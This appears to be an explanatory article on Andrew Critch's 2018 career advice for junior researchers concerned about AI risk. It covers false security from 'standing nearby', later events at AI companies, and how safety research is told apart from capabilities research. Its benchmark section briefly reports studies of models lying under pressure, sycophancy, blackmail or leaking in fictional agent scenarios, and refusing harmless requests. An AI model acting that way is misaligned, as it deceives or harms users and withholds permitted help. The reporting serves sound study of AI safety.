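# Andrew Critch's 2018 career advice for junior researchers worried about AI existential risk

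## What the post says and where it came from

*Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers* is a short post that appeared on 12 May 2018 on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and artificial intelligence. Rob Bensinger published it, but apart from a two-sentence introduction, the text is Andrew Critch's, copied with his permission from an e-mail thread. It discusses whether people who think AI might turn out to be very dangerous, and want to do something about it, should work on AI themselves. At the time, some advisers said they should, because it would be good to have careful people involved. Critch thought this advice was harmful, but he also did not want to keep worried young people out of ordinary AI research. He wanted them to get into a good graduate school, learn, and wait to contribute to safety until they knew enough.

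AI existential risk ("AI x-risk" in the post's title) is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, or to do it better or more cheaply, for example by developing a training method that lets a program learn to translate from half as many examples. Safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing harm, especially catastrophic harm, for example by finding ways to detect when a system is misleading its operators. People disagree about how clearly the two can be separated, and some prefer to think about the order in which technologies arrive. They use the term differential technological development for speeding up the technologies that make a dangerous one safer, relative to those that make it more dangerous.

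### Critch and Bensinger

Critch trained as a mathematician. According to his website, he began a PhD in algebraic geometry at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2008, switched to algebraic statistics in 2011 because he had become fascinated by machine learning, and finished in 2013. While a student, he co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on decision-making, and in 2013 he took leave from a postdoctoral job in Ohio to build it up. He then worked in algorithmic stock trading in New York, at Jane Street Capital according to his LessWrong profile. From 2015 to 2017 he was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the dangers of AI smarter than people.

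In March 2018 MIRI announced that Critch was leaving for good. He had already been on leave to help launch two organisations, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which helps research groups with their operations, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at the university. CHAI had now made him its first research scientist, though his CV dates his work there from 2017. So when he wrote the e-mail he was five years past his doctorate and had recently taken a university post. His career had roughly followed the path he recommends, with a long stretch of learning before any safety research, although his graduate study was in mathematics and he also worked in finance. He now runs a company, Encultured AI, and spends about a day a week at CHAI. MATS, a training programme for new AI safety researchers, lists him as a mentor.

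Bensinger has worked at MIRI since 2013, according to MIRI's page on him, and works on communications there. His forum profile says that his posts give his own views and not necessarily his employer's. The post is therefore one researcher's opinion, passed on by a former colleague, and not the official position of MIRI or CHAI. *Taking AI Risk Seriously*, another person's account of several informal conversations with Critch, also passes on his advice. It covers more topics, including owning stock in the right companies and getting psychologically ready for the world to change.

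The post began as an e-mail and reads like one. Critch reports what he has seen and heard among researchers, says what he fears, and refers to one earlier piece of his own on making use of academia. He cites no studies or figures.

### A field of a few dozen people

The advice mattered more in 2018 than the same advice would now, because so few people did this work. A later LessWrong thread, *How much funding and researchers were in AI and AI safety*, asked readers to help count them. One respondent had listed 37 researchers with a safety focus in September 2018, four months after Critch's post. Most were at PhD level or above and concerned with AI of general, human-like ability. The 37 did not include MIRI's own staff or another 38 people who spent part of their time on safety. A member of CHAI, the Berkeley group, estimated that it had the equivalent of 8 to 11 researchers that year, but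 found even this hard to count because new doctoral students arrived in August and interns came and went.

Another respondent guessed that 10,000 people were doing capabilities research, based on attendance at the two big machine-learning conferences of 2018 (about 8,500 at one and 4,000 at the other) and staff numbers at Google and DeepMind. The respondent said the figure could be off by a factor of ten. Even if it was ten times too high, capabilities researchers would still have outnumbered everyone doing safety research, including part-timers, by about ten to one.

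Other estimates from around then are of the same order. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, wrote in 2017 that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on how to make AI safe. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* collects several more, among them Benjamin Todd's figure of about 30 researchers in 2017 and a report in Vox of about 50 people working full-time on technical safety in 2020. These numbers disagree partly because the people counting had different ideas of who belongs. For comparison, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) arrives at roughly 600 full-time equivalents in technical safety work and 500 in non-technical work such as policy. (The same analysis also has figures for earlier years, but they run too high, because its model gives each organisation its present headcount all the way back to its founding.)

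The field was small but growing. In AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), Seb Farquhar wrote that it had grown quickly in the three years since Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Much of that growth depended on field-building, which means using courses, fellowships and career advice to increase the number and skill of the people in a research field. In a field this small, a standard piece of advice could have visible effects. If ten newcomers who would otherwise have done safety research followed it and joined capabilities teams, the field would lose the equivalent of more than a quarter of the 37 people on the September list.

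### One message for advisers, another for juniors

Roughly the first two thirds of the post are for people who give career advice. Critch objects to telling those who "really care about AI safety" to go into capabilities research, and he singles out the slogan "do AI yourself, so you're around to help make it safe" as bad general-purpose advice to spread. The slogan recommends what he calls "standing nearby", which means being a concerned person close to dangerous technology without doing work that makes it safer.

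In his first sentence, Critch exempts from this objection very junior researchers who use general AI research to build up their skills until they can contribute to safety. They must intend to move on to safety work, so being junior is not enough. Critch never says where "very junior" stops. A first-year doctoral student is clearly junior enough. It is less clear whether the exception covers someone three years into an engineering job at an AI company who still means to switch to safety one day.

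Critch worries that people concerned about AI existential risk who take capabilities jobs will feel pressure to pretend, to themselves or to others, that their work is relevant to safety, and that everyone will then feel safer than they should. Pretending this to oneself is usually called rationalisation, which means finding a justification for work one already does without checking whether the justification is true. Before giving this reason, Critch says he is not arguing from the fear that these recruits will advance AI capabilities a little and so make the future marginally worse, or that they will try to change their company's culture, fail, and lose heart. He doesn't call either fear groundless, but his objection would stand even if someone showed that a single extra researcher hardly speeds up AI at all.

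Under the word "Important", Critch then writes that everything so far in the post has been "advice about what advice to give". He tells worried junior researchers what at first sounds like the opposite of that advice: "I do not wish to discourage you from going into AI capabilities research."

The two messages are compatible because they answer different questions. One is whether a given person would do well to spend some years in capabilities research. The other is what happens when advisers tell a whole population of worried people to do so for the sake of safety. Critch says he separates them because giving advice creates social pressure and invites rationalisation. Suppose a student joins a group working on image recognition because a respected adviser said that the world needs careful people there. That advice gives the student a reason to believe that the job helps with safety, and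 some embarrassment to face if it doesn't. Another student who joins the same group to find out how these systems work may do the same experiments, but has made no claim about safety that needs defending.

I think the distinction holds up as long as the two audiences are separate, but they aren't on a public website, where juniors read the part meant for advisers and advisers can repeat the part meant for juniors. Critch's exception also covers only the very junior, while his later message to juniors addresses anyone who is worried about AI and thinking about a career in AI research. An older reader could reasonably be unsure which part applies to them.

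Critch advises junior researchers to go to graduate school first and contribute to safety later. He describes this as a change from "consume" mode, research done mainly to learn, to "produce" mode, research done mainly to give others something useful. His case for graduate school rests entirely on learning. He never mentions credentials, or says that a doctorate creates opportunities, impresses employers or lends authority to someone's warnings. The first commenter liked the idea of pursuing "career growth" and AI safety separately. That is a natural reading but slightly different from what Critch wrote, since the only growth he discusses is in a person's understanding of safety.

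### How readers took it

The post did well by LessWrong's standards. In 2025 it had 120 karma, the site's tally of reader votes, and 25 comments. Only two posts from the week of 7 to 14 May 2018 had more karma. People kept linking to it for years, as late as January 2025 in a guide to doing a PhD in AI safety. The post's warning is for people who give advice, and a moderator picked it for the site's curated list of featured posts, saying that it was "concretely helpful advice to advice givers" and that it drew attention to a general reasoning error that is easy to make.

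Rohin Shah summarised the post under "Field building" in Alignment Newsletter #7, on 21 May 2018. The newsletter was his weekly digest of research on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend). According to Shah, people are commonly advised to do capabilities research "in order to skill up so they can later contribute to safety", and Critch worries that those who follow this advice will rationalise their work as relevant to safety. But Critch's first sentence exempts very junior researchers who do almost the same thing, using general AI research to "improve their skills until they're able to contribute to AI safety later". Shah therefore presents the practice that Critch excuses as the one Critch is worried about. The slogan that Critch attacks is about being present, not about building skills.

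Shah's slip is understandable. In his introduction, Bensinger describes the problem as sending "junior" researchers into capabilities work, without the "very". Critch warns juniors in graduate school against telling themselves that their projects might help with safety, so he does think learners can fall into the same habit. Shah also ends his summary by noting that Critch would still send young researchers to graduate school in AI, without any pressure to do safety research there. But someone who read only the newsletter would probably conclude that Critch had doubts about learning on capabilities projects, and would then be puzzled to find him recommending graduate school.

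Shah felt "pretty unqualified to have an opinion" on how strong the effect is, since it lay far outside his experience. He still thought it worth bearing in mind and urged people to read the full post, where Critch supports the claim better. Shah's response seems fair given Critch's evidence, which came from talking to climate scientists and political scientists about why they did their research. Critch gave no count of how many AI researchers had gone the same way.

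## Why Critch warned against joining AI research just to be present

Critch's case against the slogan is mostly about how people behave, and it could apply to any dangerous technology. In *Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers* he makes it in running prose, but it comes down to five claims:

1. People who take capabilities jobs because they care about safety feel pressure to call their work relevant to safety.
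2. Many of them give in without checking whether the work really is relevant.
3. Other people see all this concern and take it as a sign that someone is handling safety.
4. Because the problem seems to be in hand, people do less real safety work.
5. Having concerned people around doesn't by itself make the technology safer, so nothing makes up for the loss.

Suppose a donor is deciding whether to fund an independent safety group. She hears that half the researchers at a big AI company worry about extinction, concludes that the company is dealing with the risk, and gives her money to something else. Nobody has lied to her, but those researchers may be spending all their time making the company's models faster.

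Critch attributes the false sense of security to the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like things more the more often they encounter them. He doesn't explain how the effect applies here, but presumably he means that people grow comfortable with a company's work when they keep meeting thoughtful, worried people who do it.

Critch makes one exception to his claim that presence doesn't help, for people "doing technical safety research". A researcher on a company's safety team is therefore not standing nearby in his sense, though it can be hard to say which research counts as safety research. The exception doesn't cover someone who writes the company's safety rules or argues with its managers.

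Critch also objects that wanting to be present can worsen the race between AI companies. People who believe in the power of presence may start a new company if the existing ones are careless or far away. The new competitor gives the others a reason to hurry, even if its founders are completely honest with themselves about their work and do excellent safety research.

### Tree roots and voting theorems

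Critch says he has seen this rationalising in two other fields. He knows environmentalists who tell themselves they are "working on" climate change by studying the roots of an arbitrary species of tree. When he asks how this will help, some answer only that it seems relevant somehow. Others say that X might help with Y, which might help with Z, which might help with the climate, and add that defending the relevance of their work isn't their job. He has also met political scientists who worry about nuclear war but spend their time slightly generalising an edge case of a voting theorem. When he asks, they say they don't think anyone will ever use the result.

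He also knows people in both fields who do much better. Some climate scientists seem to have made a Fermi estimate of their chance of soon discovering a bacterium that could safely remove excess carbon from the air. A Fermi estimate is a rough calculation that multiplies a few guessed quantities. With invented numbers, there might be a 1 in 10 chance that such a bacterium exists, a 1 in 20 chance that it would be safe to release, and a 1 in 50 chance that the scientist finds it, which multiply to 1 in 10,000. That chance is small, but the benefit would be enormous, and a colleague can dispute each guess. Some political scientists start from an outcome they want and work backwards to what the world would need for it to happen.

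Critch is happy for society to fund the study of roots, as long as everyone understands that the money supports intellectual freedom and not climate change prevention.

Critch calls the bad pattern "extremely prevalent" based on anecdotes rather than counts. He also relied mostly on what researchers told him, which is unfair to anyone who does useful work but explains it badly. The anecdotes support only the first half of his argument. They show people making excuses for their research, but not a government or funder doing less about the climate because so many ecologists seemed to care.

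For *Anonymous advice*, the charity 80,000 Hours asked 22 people it considered well informed whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take jobs that advance capabilities, and eleven replied. One had noticed that people at capabilities labs tend to believe, or come to believe, that alignment will be fairly easy, and guessed that motivated reasoning and conformity explained much of this. Another would not be surprised if someone joined OpenAI or DeepMind to build skills, made friends there, and came to agree that the risk was overblown without hearing any argument that would have convinced them before they joined. A third warned readers not to fall for "paper-thin excuses about far-flung dreams of alignment relevance".

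The warning about excuses is very close to Critch's. The other two describe something a bit different, since a person who stops worrying does no safety work but doesn't show colleagues any concern either. Some of the eleven also disagreed with him. One saw significant benefits in having people who understand the risks in prominent positions throughout AI organisations, and thought the incentives already driving capabilities work far outweighed anything a few worried recruits could add. Another would support taking a capabilities job to lobby for safety if the post was very senior, but oppose it if the post was junior.

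### Is a bigger field worth some rationalising?

A commenter on Critch's post accepted that most people rationalise, but argued that growing the field is still worth it. The commenter guessed that 20% of the people in a field produce 80% of its important advances, and that the same split holds again among that 20%. Then 4% of the people (0.2 × 0.2) would produce 64% of the advances (0.8 × 0.8), and the other 96% would produce 36%. The commenter took the 4% to be people who choose their work strategically, like the climate scientists with their Fermi estimates.

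In a field of 1,000 people that produces 100 units of progress, the 40 strategic members would produce 64 units, or 1.6 each, and the other 960 would produce 36 units, or about 0.04 each. A field that admitted only strategic people would give up more than a third of its progress, and the commenter suspected that it would struggle to keep everyone else out anyway. The commenter suggested growing the field as much as possible, knowing that a few newcomers would turn out to be strategic and the rest would add a little.

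The commenter's sums treat an unstrategic researcher as adding very little at worst, and leave out the harm Critch thinks such a person can do by reassuring everyone else. For the field to be better off without the 960, the false security they create would have to destroy more than 36 units, which is over 56% of what the strategic researchers produce. Every 43 unstrategic researchers would have to cancel out the output of one strategic researcher.

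When an adviser can't tell in advance who will be strategic, it would take even more harm to make recruiting a mistake. A hundred average recruits contribute 10 units in total, so the harm would have to cancel the work of about six strategic people to outweigh that. Critch gives no reason to expect losses that large.

But the 36 units come from people working in the safety field. People who follow the slogan join capabilities teams, where Critch thinks their presence does nothing for safety. If he is right, the 960 produce nothing and any harm reverses the conclusion. If they produce a tenth of what the commenter supposed, false security only has to reduce the strategic people's output by about 6% to reverse it. So the reply is a good argument for growing the safety field, but it only supports the slogan if concerned people inside AI companies do some good there.

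### What concerned insiders have achieved

In the summer of 2023, the AI company Anthropic published a "responsible scaling policy", which set out the safeguards it would need as its models became more powerful. According to 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, rewritten August 2024), this seems to have influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to create similar policies within the following year. Company safety teams can also study stronger models and use more computing power than outsiders can. Critch's exception covers the safety teams, but much of the work on policies isn't technical research, so his claim that nothing else helps looks too strong.

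These gains can be temporary. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, says that Anthropic weakened its policy in February 2026 by dropping its unilateral commitments to pause (Constantin, *'Not a safe AI company'*, 2026). *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) suggests that other companies weakened theirs too.

OpenAI's Superalignment team is a better test of the false-security argument. OpenAI set it up in 2023 to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and publicly promised it 20% of the company's computing power. In spring 2024 several senior members left, complaining of a lack of support, and OpenAI then dissolved the team. 80,000 Hours reports that the team had not received the promised computing power, and concludes that OpenAI was investing less in safety than many people had thought.

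That is a false sense of security, but it arose differently from the one Critch described. The team did technical safety research, so its members had no need to pretend their work was relevant. The reassurance came from the company's promise. Insiders corrected the mistake by leaving and saying why. They could easily have stayed quiet, because until May 2024 OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. Outsiders would therefore have been wrong to take former employees' silence as a good sign.

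The charity also lists internal complaints and whistleblowing among a worried employee's options, but it thinks they could backfire and in many cases won't make a difference.

### New companies and the race

Later events supported Critch's remark about new competitors. In 2021, seven people left OpenAI to start Anthropic, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI about safety. By 2024, Anthropic was one of the four leading frontier AI companies (those that build the most capable models), according to 80,000 Hours. It raised more than $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

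So people worried about safety did create a major competitor. It is harder to say whether AI would have advanced more slowly without Anthropic, since its founders would have worked somewhere else, quite possibly at OpenAI. We also can't tell from the founding whether they were rationalising. Anthropic does a lot of safety research, and its founders could have been right about all of it and still have sped up the race.

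Anthropic argues that powerful AI is coming whether or not it builds frontier models, so it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. According to 80,000 Hours, a responsible company with the best models could find dangers early and warn people credibly, set standards that rivals copy, and lobby governments for useful rules. But the charity also points out that all these companies face the same commercial pressure to build more powerful AI quickly, which makes them behave more alike.

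Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, is less patient with the argument. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (posting as So8res, 2026) describes AI leaders' excuse as the claim that they can't stop AI development but can race more safely than their competitors. Soares doesn't claim to know the right thing to do in that position, but argues that anyone who takes on the job of building superintelligence has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

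Some insiders have reached a similar view. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. According to Fortune (2026), Coxon said the two companies were more focused on beating each other and their global competitors than on safety. This is one person's judgement about racing, and it doesn't show that Coxon's former colleagues deceive themselves about their work.

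The broadest accusation came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Its signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Soares and Mark Nitzberg, the executive director of CHAI, also signed. They head the two Berkeley institutions where Critch has worked on AI safety. Within a week the statement had more than 1,000 signatures.

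The statement's signatories say that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself, yet is racing to build it first. They also accuse the company of lobbying for self-serving regulation, which has little to do with Critch's argument. But their accusation that Anthropic uses "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" is the false-security argument applied to a company instead of a worried individual. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, came even closer to Critch when he warned of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good", in a comment that Constantin quotes.

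Outsiders can't see whether Anthropic has convinced itself of anything, and the statement is no evidence of what its staff believe. The signatures also count a little against Critch's argument. If visible concern reliably lulled people, one would expect the company best known for its concern to face less criticism of this kind, not more.

There is also some evidence that Anthropic's concern makes a difference. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies on matters such as risk assessment and governance. Anthropic came first of nine, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported that it led in five of the six categories. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, signed the statement against Anthropic, so the ranking is unlikely to be a favour. (Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models openly.)

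However, the top-ranked company earned a C+. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, similarly credited the company with a "relatively strong (but I think still inadequate) safety culture". Concerned people can apparently make one company better than its rivals on safety, but concluding from this that the company is safe is the mistake Critch was worried about.

### What career guides now say about company jobs

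Career guides have moved towards Critch's position, though they don't all give his reasons. Charlie Rogers-Smith's 2022 guide, *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, recommended jobs at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but as places to do alignment work. Rogers-Smith told students not to worry about whether their first research projects helped with alignment, much as Critch had told junior researchers. He also agreed with Critch's commenter that a few people have most of the impact, but drew nearly the opposite lesson from it. He thought most readers would do more good with great work in another area, such as policy or security, than with mediocre alignment research.

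80,000 Hours changed its advice more visibly. An earlier version of its review *Should you work at a leading AI company?* listed the chance to shape a lab's approach to governance, security and standards as an advantage of working there. The rewritten version omits this. The charity now says that wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason you take a role there", although it can be a bonus. It lists financial and social incentives that might make it harder to think objectively about risks among the disadvantages.

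The charity recommends jobs that aim directly at reducing catastrophic risk, which includes technical safety research but also governance, safety policy and protecting models from theft. That is broader than Critch's exception. It says that the vast majority of jobs at these companies mainly speed up AI, and advises readers to steer clear of them unless they trust the company's leadership enough to "feel awesome" about it. (The charity discloses that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president.)

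The charity still thinks that a frontier company is one of the best places to learn about AI, and it quotes one of its anonymous experts in support. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021. The expert argued that one more person adds 1/6,000 to the field, while the safety field gains much more from what that person learns. The charity sees some merit in this argument but is wary of it, because people can use the same reasoning to justify harmful work. The calculation also doesn't address Critch's objection, which didn't depend on recruits speeding up AI.

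Much of the charity's advice for those who do join is about keeping their own judgement. It suggests having friends outside the company, staying in touch with people who worry about AI risk, and being financially ready to quit. It also tells employees to notice if their role changes. The charity has heard that some companies suggest that applicants for jobs reducing catastrophic risk try out for other roles instead.

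## Whether safety research can be told apart from capabilities research

Critch exempts people "doing technical safety research" from his complaint about standing nearby, so anyone applying his advice has to know which research counts. The longest thread under *Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers* was about whether that is possible. The first commenter doubted the line was as clear as Critch made it sound, citing data efficiency, a system's ability to learn from few examples. Improving it looks like ordinary capabilities research, since it is an established mainstream topic and the commenter didn't think it appeared on any safety research agenda.

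One plan for making AI safe, value learning, is to have a system learn from examples what people care about. If that takes a huge number of examples, collecting them will be slow, and a company in a race may cut corners. A data-efficient system could work out what its user meant from a few examples of what to do and what not to do. The commenter saw arguments for and against safety researchers working on data efficiency for this reason, and wasn't sure they should. An obvious argument against it is that the same advance would make other AI products cheaper to build.

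### The C programming language and a grid of paradigms

The commenter thought that most existing safety work took one of two approaches. Some researchers treat safety as an application and use today's AI techniques to build prototypes of safe systems. The commenter expected people to throw these prototypes away as techniques improved, so the work would stop being useful soon after the researchers had drawn the architecture diagram. Other researchers treat safety as a security problem and look for flaws that AI systems might have. But flaws are specific to particular systems. For example, the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text with a special character, which causes many security holes. A small industry exploits and guards against these holes, and it exists only because C became popular.

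The commenter preferred to treat safety as differential technological development, in which researchers work out which capabilities a safe AI needs and a dangerous one doesn't, and advance those. By this reasoning, someone in the 1980s who wanted future computers to be secure should probably have promoted a different programming language instead of patching C programs. The commenter admitted that the equivalent for AI looks more like capabilities research than safety research.

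When someone asked what this would mean in practice, the commenter proposed a grid. One side would list paradigms that might overtake deep learning (the training of large neural networks behind today's leading AI systems), and the other would list desirable properties, such as interpretability, robustness to unfamiliar conditions, and calibration (confidence that matches how often one is right). Researchers would fill in which paradigms have or could acquire each property, then campaign for the most promising one that people might adopt.

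Someone replied that for most of these properties, safety researchers were still looking for any approach that might work and also be competitive. Most entries in the grid would be "no" or "maybe if we did more research", and there was nothing yet to campaign for. The original commenter answered that nobody had put even a blog post's worth of effort into the idea, and that a task can be hard in one framework and easy in another. That is true, but no rival has overtaken deep learning since, so its flaws have not been as temporary as the C analogy suggested.

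*A note about differential technological development* criticises people who defend research that advances capabilities by saying that it advances alignment more. Suppose that aligning a very capable AI takes 1,000 person-years of work. Many people can share 900 of them, but the other 100 are split into four pieces that each take 25 years, however many researchers there are. A project that saves 50 of the shareable person-years but brings dangerous AI a year closer could then do more harm than good, because extra researchers can't replace the lost year. One commenter added that differential technological development is "very fuzzy to reason about", since most of the ways it could help haven't happened yet, and that motivated reasoning will lead people to conclude that their own work is good. Critch had the same worry about researchers who rationalise.

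### Adversarial examples

The discussion then turned to one property on the grid, resistance to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model err. Defending against them sounds like safety research, while reducing a model's ordinary error rate sounds like capabilities research. A commenter called catherio said some researchers were beginning to think the two problems might not be separate, and cited a paper then called "Adversarial Spheres".

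In that paper, now titled *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) gave models a simple task. Each data point lies on one of two spheres with the same centre, and the model has to say which. They proved that on the inner sphere, which has radius 1, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

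Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where p is the model's accuracy, n is the number of dimensions, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a fraction p of a normal distribution lies below. For a model with 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, this is 2.33/√500, or about 0.10. That is very close. When the researchers drew 10,000 random points from the sphere, the nearest two were 1.25 apart.

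In 500 dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface lies near its equator, wherever one draws the equator. Suppose all the errors sit in a cap around one pole, the arrangement that keeps them furthest from the other points. To cover even 1% of the surface, the cap has to stretch almost to the equator, where most of the other points are. Doubling the average distance from a point to the nearest error would require cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000.

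If real data behaved like this, the only way to make a model much more robust would be to make it more accurate, and safety researchers and capabilities researchers would be doing the same job. The first commenter saw this implication and noted that, taken to the extreme, it means all software advances are good and all hardware advances are bad.

The same commenter doubted the premise, comparing the model's errors to red polka dots on a white sheet. The error rate is the chance that a dart hits red, and robustness is the distance from a dart that landed on white to the nearest dot. For the same total area of red, a few big dots leave most darts further from red than many tiny ones do, so robustness also depends on the shape of the errors. The commenter suspected that the analogy might fail in high dimensions. On the sphere it mostly does, because the theorem holds for errors of any shape,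 and even one big dot leaves the average point only 0.10 from red.

The analogy works much better for images. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed an artificial set of errors that covers 1% of the data but lies at an average distance of 6.59. An ordinary network they trained had an error rate of 0.7% and an average distance of only 1.3. In principle, a model could therefore be far more robust without being any more accurate. They also noted that other researchers had already improved robustness without reducing test error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also concludes that the sphere result probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself. So there is some room here for safety research that isn't just capabilities research.

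### What safety benchmarks measure

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for the same overlap across the whole field. They combined 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative one means more capable models tend to do worse on safety. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and the researchers counted anything below 40% as low.

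Around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. Often this depended on the choice of test more than on the property in question, as these examples show. (For calibration, the comparison is with accuracy on a general-knowledge test.)

| Property | Test that tracks capability | Test that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to adversarial inputs | ANLI, tricky language questions: 81.5% | TAP, jailbreak prompts written by an AI: −42.8% |
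| Calibration | Brier score: 95.5% | RMS calibration error: 20.1% |
| Ethics | ETHICS, recognising moral considerations: 82.2% | MACHIAVELLI, behaviour in text games: −49.9% |
| Bias | BBQ, questions with a clear answer: 76.8% | BBQ, ambiguous questions: −37.3% |

The first commenter argued that a well-calibrated AI wouldn't need a perfect model of human values because it would know when to ask, and so thought that improving machine-learning models was the most useful thing to do. But the Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy, so a more accurate model usually gets a better score even if its calibration is no better. A researcher who relied on that score could believe they had made AI safer when they had only made it more accurate.

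A high correlation suggests that more capable models will improve on a property anyway, even if it is important, so Ren and colleagues recommend working on problems that will persist or get worse. Sycophancy, the tendency to repeat back the answer a user prefers, was one of these, with a correlation of −66.8%. They also describe "safety by association", in which people treat research as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it. Critch feared that people in capabilities jobs would mislabel their work, but the work of the people he exempted can be mislabeled too.

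Later studies have also had mixed results. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, separated honesty from accuracy by testing whether models lie under pressure, and found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that tests of ethics and bias agreed more with capability tests than with other tests of the same property. But refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones were clearly separate properties, and models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other.

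In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, a study of AI agents, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that models with more knowledge completed more tasks (a correlation of +0.60) but were more likely to blackmail or leak information in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and avoiding these behaviors). The second correlation shrank to −0.16 when they expanded the sample to 40 models, so it may not mean much. Models with similar knowledge scores also differed in safety depending on who developed them. This is what one would expect if developers can make a model safer without making it more capable, though it doesn't prove that safety work caused the difference.

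### Did learning from human feedback serve safety or products?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known technique that some people count as safety research and others as capabilities research. People compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Paul Christiano worked on it from 2017 to 2020 as alignment research. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, still defends his decision to work on it, but says that RLHF research isn't automatically good and that people should reject a "vague association" between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment.

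A critic in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation, and credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success. Someone replying doubted that the original RLHF research made so much difference, arguing that the team that built ChatGPT would pretty obviously have used RLHF or something equally good anyway, and that if people hadn't adopted RLHF, it would most likely have been because cruder methods worked just as well.

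Both could be partly right. If someone else would have developed RLHF a year later, the early research brought the race forward by a year but didn't cause all of it. The benefits to safety researchers also came only a year sooner. The benchmark results in *Safetywashing* suggest why RLHF was so useful commercially. The two tests of how much people like a model's answers had correlations of 78.7% and 62.1% with capability.

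A speaker in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a talk published by FAR.AI, described a "ditch of danger". Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, but a somewhat better aligned one is useful, so companies have a huge incentive to release it before it is trustworthy. If so, a technique can succeed as alignment research and still increase the danger for a while.

Ngo (2024), in *Defining alignment research*, thinks the distinction confuses people because alignment and capabilities are primarily properties of AI systems, not of research. It makes sense to ask whether a model is capable or aligned, but a single project can easily change both. Ngo suggests asking instead whether research studies a model's internal workings or only its behaviour, and whether it concerns worst cases or average ones. RLHF trains a model on people's ratings of its behaviour, so it falls on the less promising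 side of at least the first distinction.

### Critch's 2024 essay

In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, Critch (2024) says that no research field is definitely helpful, including technical safety and technical alignment, though researchers naturally want to find one so that they don't have to worry about how others will apply their work. An AI that obeys its user can help that user build a dangerous AI, for example by writing code. Critch also says that advances in safety and alignment "almost always" bring powerful AI closer, because companies use them to ship products and build internal tools faster.

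The essay doesn't mention the 2018 post, but it narrows the exemption. The 2018 wording sounds as though technical safety research reliably helps. By 2024, he thought its benefit depended on who receives the results and what they do with them. He isn't telling people to stop, and he doesn't think faster progress is always bad. He was happy with how quickly OpenAI released GPT-4 because it helped the public come to grips with AI.

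Some readers thought Critch was attacking a position that few people hold. One objected that most safety researchers believe only that their work is likely to help, not that it is certain to. Another argued that making AI more obedient could be worthwhile on average even if some people misuse it. Both objections seem reasonable, but they treat the benefit as a matter of probability, so someone has to estimate it. A third reader pointed out that career advisers who recommend a "safety role" over a "capabilities role" often don't make that estimate.

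Labels like these are still a useful first guess, but they aren't enough to base advice on. Critch's 2018 test doesn't rely on them. He asked the environmentalists how their work was likely to have an impact, and criticised people who don't check their own answers. Someone working on data efficiency could answer the same question by naming a value-learning method that is short of data, estimating how much their work would help it, and explaining why this outweighs the help that everyone else building AI would get. If they can say only that data efficiency might help value learning, which might help safety, they are giving the same kind of answer the environmentalists gave Critch.

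A member of a safety team should have to justify their project as safety research too. For a calibration project, they could show that calibration error falls while the model's accuracy stays the same, then say who will use the method and for what. Careful people will still disagree about some of these estimates, as they do about RLHF, but they can at least find out which step they disagree on.

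## Graduate school first, contributions later

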